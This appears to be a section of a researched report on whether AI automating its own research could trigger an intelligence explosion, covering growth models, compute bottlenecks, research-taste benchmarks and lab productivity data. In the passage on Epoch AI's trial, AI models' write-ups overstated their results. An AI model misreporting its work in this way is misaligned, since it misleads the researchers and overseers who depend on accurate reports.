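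### Singularities that come from the measure

A curve can also shoot up towards infinity because of what its vertical axis measures. For example, an AI's chance of making a serious mistake in any hour of work might start at 5% and fall by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Chance of no mistake in an hour | Average time between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 1 | 96% | 25 hours |
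| 2 | 97% | 33 hours |
| 3 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 4 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column rises in a straight line, while the last column follows a hyperbola with a singularity in year 5. The singularity only marks when the AI stops making mistakes on this kind of work.

Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he used.

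METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It would become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long the tasks were. That AI might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with much less compute. So even clearly hyperbolic growth in time horizons would be poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

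The test for a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than the test for acceleration does. Progress may seem to accelerate when measured by ability but not by its logarithm. But if ability grows past every limit by some date, its logarithm does too, so researchers using either measure should agree on whether growth is singular. Researchers may still disagree when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't, as with reliability, which can't exceed 100%, and the time between mistakes, which has no upper limit.

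Data from a limited period cannot settle whether growth will lead to a singularity. Suppose a measure of ability grew at a rate of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, ability would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would increase about three-trillionfold in two years but never become singular. Ord therefore regards an elasticity above 1, the sign of self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues look for, as evidence for an explosion but not proof. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would be useful because those figures bear directly on how far the loop can speed up, and outsiders mostly have to guess at them.

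### Still too fast for institutions

Ord's theorem removes the infinity from most forecasts, but few people had taken that infinity literally. The theorem does much less to rule out rapid progress. If research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a law that took two years to draft and pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of change. Ord thinks self-improvement could be dangerous even without an explosion, and he uses the same tenfold example to warn against taking comfort from his result.

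In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. His median date for AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of science is 2038, but he could not rule out it arriving within nine months.

In the same interview he argued that a newly trained superintelligent system would resemble a brilliant graduate. It could be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still lack the experience, relationships and trust that a chief executive needs. He guessed that reaching a senior level would take it between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. That delay would give some employers and regulators time to adjust. They would have much less time in mathematics and programming, where an AI can gain most of its experience inside a data centre.

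## Whether better judgement can replace experiments and compute

Suppose a laboratory automates its research and gains the equivalent of a million new researchers, but no extra chips. They would have far more ideas than they could test. People who expect a software intelligence explosion think the researchers could make up for the shortage of chips by choosing experiments better. Doubters think the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the weak-link argument applied to AI research itself, and it is one of the clearest disagreements between the two sides.

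### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If research labour L and compute for experiments K have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), the form that Davidson and Houlden use with their central values.

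The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 250,500 times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 2 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 32 times | 2 times |

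A thousandfold increase in labour therefore multiplies research effort by 266 if σ is 2, but only by about 2 if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase already multiplies effort by 1.98, so further increases add almost nothing.

The third column is for ρ = −0.2, a value Davidson considers in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. This limit rules out a singularity on fixed compute unless ideas get easier to find. Mild complementarity therefore stops runaway growth in this formula, but only strong complementarity would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

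### What company records show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their 27 company-years of data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers' labour are probably good substitutes.

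The answer depends on what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu first use raw research compute. They then use the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading model, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train that model. They repeat both calculations with different parts of the data and different price measures.

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
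|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value an elasticity of substitution can take. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too. The two methods give opposite answers because calculations became much cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies kept buying these experiments even though the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

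These data can't show which answer is right. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it always equals a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this means assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments that year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as training, not a third as much. This difference wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

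The staff numbers are also rough, because they include people who don't do research. Training compute rose steadily while chip prices fell, so their effects are hard to separate. Even the estimate for raw compute is fragile. It drops below 1 in the last row of the table, although it is too close to 1 to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if cognitive labour and compute are substitutes, the condition for a software intelligence explosion is still that r is above 1. If they are complements, there is no explosion unless each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that exception fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then produce an explosion without any AI.

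This condition may be too strict. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but they can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments the chips can run, labour never outgrows experiments, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1, however complementary the two are. This argument works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments whose models reach a fixed level of ability, but not if useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, as Whitfill and Wu's second method assumes.

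In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. More data of the same kind would not help much, because counts of a company's own staff and chips leave out the ideas it took from universities and rivals.

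### Methods that need scale

Researchers may need large experiments because some of the best methods look unimpressive in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

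Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network researchers commonly used for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for inventions they didn't test, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

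They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Transformers needed about an eighth of the LSTMs' compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If this trend continues up to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage reaches 352-fold. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by changing how they divided compute between larger models and more training text, and this change also matters more at large scale.

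In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. More than 10 of those come from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

This finding weakens the estimates of r for software. If much of the measured progress came from using known methods on larger computers, progress would slow when compute stopped growing, even if researchers worked just as hard. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large models that seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their efficiency isn't growing.

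However, the large figures are extrapolations. The biggest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the 352-fold estimate considerably. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning and reasoning.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

ability = min(A, T) × T

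Here A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until T grows too. Under this formula, a laboratory with fixed compute would eventually stop gaining ability from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Compute was growing quickly, so companies had little reason to develop algorithms for small training runs. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of the compute they had, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

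The reply is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Results from academic laboratories also count against relying on it too heavily. Many researchers there have had little compute, and so had good reason to look for such methods, yet the gains at small scale came to less than 100-fold in 11 years. That is about 1.5-fold a year, which is slower than progress at large scale but not negligible.

### Choosing the right experiment

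Better judgement could ease the bottleneck even if nothing else can replace experiments. Researchers with good research taste, the ability to judge in advance which ideas and experiments will prove useful, waste less compute on the rest. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, argues that it acts as a multiplier on compute.

A made-up example shows how large the multiplier could be. Suppose 5 ideas in 100 work, and testing each takes one experiment. A laboratory that picks ideas at random runs an average of 20 experiments for each success. Now suppose an AI screens the ideas first, and judges 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones correctly. It approves 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones, so the laboratory runs 23 experiments for 4 successes, or about 6 for each. The same compute therefore produces about 3.5 times as many successes. The AI wrongly rejects one good idea,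 but this hardly matters if new ideas are easy to generate.

With perfect foresight, the laboratory would run one experiment for each success, and the same compute would produce 20 times as many successes. Better screening can't improve on that, because the laboratory still has to run an experiment to confirm each successful idea. Further gains would have to come from better ideas or smaller experiments to confirm them.

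Whitfill and Wu's second method allows for smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size of the leading model, they can run a thousand times as many. A constant advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether growth explodes. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, the bottleneck would keep easing.

The comparison of LSTMs and transformers shows both the promise and the difficulty of using small models to predict how large ones will perform. Someone who looked only at the smallest models would have seen an eightfold advantage for the transformer and missed most of its advantage at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues did better by measuring how the advantage grew and extending the trend. But nobody can be sure that the trend holds without training a very large LSTM.

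### Predicting the results of experiments

The most direct test of this skill is to have a model predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing programs in eight machine-learning competitions. AI models proposed the ideas and carried them out. Five models then predicted each new score from the original program, its score and the proposed change.

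The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.49). In 82% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt, but it underestimated large effects, predicting an improvement of about 1.2 units on average when the real one was 2. Its R² varied from 0.94 in a competition to detect abusive comments to 0.39 in one to identify dog breeds. More reasoning raised its overall R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest.

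In a simple statistical model by Bansal and colleagues, the idea that an AI rates most promising out of many achieves, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea. For Opus 5.5, whose R² is 0.49, that is 70%. Such predictions would be very useful for deciding what to test first, but they don't remove the need for testing.

The 82% figure probably overstates how well the model would do in real research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, to balance the results. It is easier to tell a plausible improvement from a change meant to lower the score than to choose among many sincere proposals, most of which will make little difference. The competition tasks are also much smaller than training a leading language model.

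Predictions improve when models can consult the results of earlier experiments. Using more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that giving a model more research knowledge could improve its ranking of ideas more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a machine-learning program will do when it runs, including how it will fail. The model uses so little computation that a laboratory could screen many candidate programs with it.

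These results support the idea that predicting outcomes can save compute, but they also show that good judgement partly depends on past experiments. Producing the records that Wang and colleagues used took more than 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, or about 65 hours per record. A laboratory working in a new area would first have to build up similar records. After that, each experiment could help it choose many later ones better.

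### Are AI systems better judges than people?

Besides predicting scores, research taste involves deciding what to do after a surprising result and which problems are worth the effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. This is clear progress, but a win rate doesn't show how much compute the better decisions would save.

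*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests whether better judgement can replace compute. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI programmer ran every experiment, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The study measured how much compute each model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem.

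Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a factor of 2.3 equals about eight months of that growth. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

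This is the strongest evidence so far that AI judgement can replace some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into an existing forecasting model, its estimated probability of a singularity driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation relies on less than a year of rapid growth, and on problems chosen because they give quick, clear feedback. The AI models' final results, regardless of the compute used, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout the period. AI systems are rapidly getting faster at matching good researchers, but their ability to surpass them is growing more slowly.

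Models do much worse at judging whole research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

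Baig and colleagues found that two models released after Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. Both scored close to chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test has serious weaknesses, some of them in the human judgements. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also made mistakes that have little to do with taste. Baig and colleagues found that some changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, and that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it.

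Models also do poorly when tested against published research. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and checked how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on concrete methods. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. They did badly, though the paper acknowledges that citations are probably a flawed measure of taste.

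The tests give different results mainly because they measure success differently. Fable 5 did only a little better than chance on TASTE, yet its close successor, Fable 5.1, was roughly level with the best human experts on TasteVal. In TasteVal, a computer measures the result, and a model that chooses a poor experiment can learn from it and try another. In TASTE, the model gets one chance, and its answer is marked against another person's opinion. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Similarly, *IdeaTaste* gives little credit for a good idea that nobody published.

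Current models therefore seem able to get more from the same compute on small, well-defined problems with quick feedback. The evidence is much weaker that they can choose the right problem or recognize a method that will work only at large scale, and those are the decisions for which experiments require the most compute.

### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI researchers. A laboratory could give many teams of AI agents the same kinds of open problem in training language models and the same number of days. It would randomly assign each team 1, 10 or 100 units of labour and, independently, 1, 10 or 100 units of compute.

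The differences should be easy to see because, with equal weights, multiplying labour by 100 at fixed compute multiplies research effort by about 30 if σ is 2, but by less than 2 if σ is 0.5. Crowding would reduce the gains in both cases, but the laboratory could estimate its effect from teams given more of both labour and compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose an easier method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would probably not settle the question, because substitutes and complements give similar results until one input far outgrows the other. Doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.46 if σ is 2 and by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart.

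To test judgement separately, the laboratory could keep labour and compute the same and change only the model that chooses the experiments. It would also have to test the best methods in much larger training runs, since methods that do best at small scale may not do so at large scale. If models with better judgement and larger teams kept finding methods that worked in the large runs while compute for experiments stayed fixed, compute would be a much weaker bottleneck than doubters believe. If their gains levelled off after the first tenfold increase in labour, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would be unlikely, at least with AI researchers like those in the experiment.

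## How strong the feedback loop is now

AI already helps build better AI in every leading laboratory, but believers and doubters disagree about whether this feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated, from data published by companies and outside researchers, that the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. They had almost no evidence for one of their three inputs.

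### Three numbers and a threshold

The estimate uses this condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

As in the growth models, r is the return to research, calculated here as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, and the staff of leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips grew at about the same rate, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1.

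The last factor is how much efficiency improves capability, which they measure in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. Models trained with 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

These two values determine how large the remaining one has to be. Models gain 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. With r at 1, research effort must double too, or the next doubling of efficiency will take longer than the last. So a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is about 15% per point as a continuous rate (1/6.5 ≈ 0.154), or 17% with compounding. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

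Cunningham and colleagues then turn to Anthropic's staff, who estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain (e^(16/6.5) ≈ 12).

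The table applies the same calculation to other gains. The loop sustains acceleration if its strength exceeds 1.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1.6 times | 3.0% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 8 times | 13.9% | 0.84 | 1.2 |
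| 12 times | 16.8% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

The fourfold figure probably overstates how much research as a whole sped up, even if the staff judged their own work correctly, because faster people still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI helped as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. It also calls a true fourfold gain very unlikely at that time.

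Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the table, a shortfall of that size corresponds to a real gain in research effort of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times. He bases his view partly on the gap between benchmarks and real research. In OpenAI's records for the first seven months of 2026, agents reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on the ECI score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Naam would have expected 80% success on tasks 16 times as long, or about four hours.

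That gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of research ability. It is weaker evidence against a strong feedback loop, because an agent that needs occasional help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

### How uncertain the inputs are

Each of the three inputs could be wrong by enough to change the answer. Setting r at 1 relies on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, r is about 2.1, and a fourfold gain in research effort is already enough, because the strength of the loop is then about 1.2 (0.56 × 2.1). If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, r is about 0.37 and the strength of the loop is about 0.2.

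Research effort may also be growing faster than the estimate assumes. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, according to the company's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because they didn't know how much of the total budget it represented. Counting it would lower r, since the same progress would have required more effort.

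The effect of efficiency on capability is the best measured of the three, but the estimate assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable. If many improvements work only at large scale, efficiency gains will add fewer points once compute stops growing. For instance, if doubling efficiency added 3 points instead of 4.5, each point would have to raise research effort by 23%.

The gain in research effort per ECI point is the least certain. Besides asking staff, Cunningham and colleagues suggest calculating it by multiplying two other quantities. The first is the percentage increase in running copies of a model that would give a company the same benefit as one extra ECI point, estimated from older data at 15 to 30%. The second is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

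By this method, the threshold looks hard to reach. If a point is equivalent to 30% more copies, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. If it is equivalent to 15%, even spending the whole budget that way would fall just short. But the 15 to 30% range comes from a 2023 analysis of earlier models, and companies don't publish how much of their budgets they spend this way. The method also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently.

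The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, but the condition is about the gain from the next point. If AI had given researchers no help over the first eight points and then made them four times as productive over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

### How much AI speeds up people

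There is some evidence that most of the gain came late. *Not So Fast: AI Coding Tools Can Actually Reduce Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, relative to the estimates, than tasks without it, although the developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive.

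The tools are now much better, so the trial is mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. Most later studies are surveys. In one that METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

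Twelvefold is also the gain that the calibration requires, but the October answers came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the whole company's. The internal model is also probably well over 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raises the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

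METR has also developed the expenditure horizon, a measure of when AI agents working alone become more expensive than people. The Decoder points out that one can learn very little from it about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that would require comparing the same researchers working with and without AI, which METR says would be extremely informative but hard to organize.

### OpenAI's records

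OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies that publish most about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organization. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them and to estimate how long a person would have needed, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

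OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* updated these figures in November. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

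According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise in the success rate may not reflect better models. If people learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it, the success rate rises even with the same model. Changes in delegation could also lower the rate, because people may delegate vaguer and harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

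People still supplied most of the important ideas. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, attributed every central idea to a person, although models helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

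These accounts fit the evidence on research taste, where AI does best on small problems with quick feedback. But they may be biased, since people tend to remember their own contributions. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means 60 people with the agents are worth 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. This is far below what Anthropic's staff reported in October. A hypothetical trade is not a precise measurement, but it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know, and the result suggests that the larger figures are inflated.

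### Anthropic's records

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude's share was above 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

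Counting lines of code ignores their quality. An agent may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code is also only one part of research. If 1% more code raised research output by a third of a percent, for example, eight times as much code would only double research output (8^(1/3) = 2).

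Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic's other main figure measures research more directly. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it could complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and they rated none as fully autonomous.

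The 26% doesn't measure how much the work matters or how much faster it goes. Leading a quarter of all tasks could contribute very little to progress if those tasks are routine, or a great deal if they used to hold up everything else. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August, when Claude led this much of the work, Anthropic thought its research was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

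### Agents working alone

Company records mostly show people and AI working together. To do the research without people, AI would have to find new methods by itself. Several trials in 2026 directly tested whether it can.

In October, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

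Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in papers they had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

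The most likely reason for the different results is that the alignment agents had a measurable target and small models on which they could test many ideas. Laboratories' own benchmarks show a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. They add that autonomous agents may quickly reach diminishing returns because they make the easy improvements first.

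The Epoch AI trial is the most relevant to self-improvement because the loop requires inventing better training methods. But it covered only one problem, and poor results from agents working alone don't show that the loop is weak, because most of the present gain comes from AI helping people.

### Whether capability is rising faster

If the loop is getting stronger, models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

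This pattern looks more like a single change of pace than a self-reinforcing process, which should keep bending the line upwards. Benjamin Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, May 2026).

Stronger evidence came six months later, on November 5, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had examined internal data over 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 staff. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that anything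 from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research expected a true fourfold gain in labour to make progress 1.75 times as fast, so the gain may have been about fourfold by October, although that looked very unlikely in April.

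Software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress. If software had contributed half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and compute kept contributing at the same rate, software would have to advance 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that it made METR's work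 harder to check.

METR takes no payment for such work, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain its finding. Its estimate of the acceleration was also higher than the one Anthropic had published. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025, measured on an internal version of the index. Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and some of that difference may come from differences between the two versions of the index.

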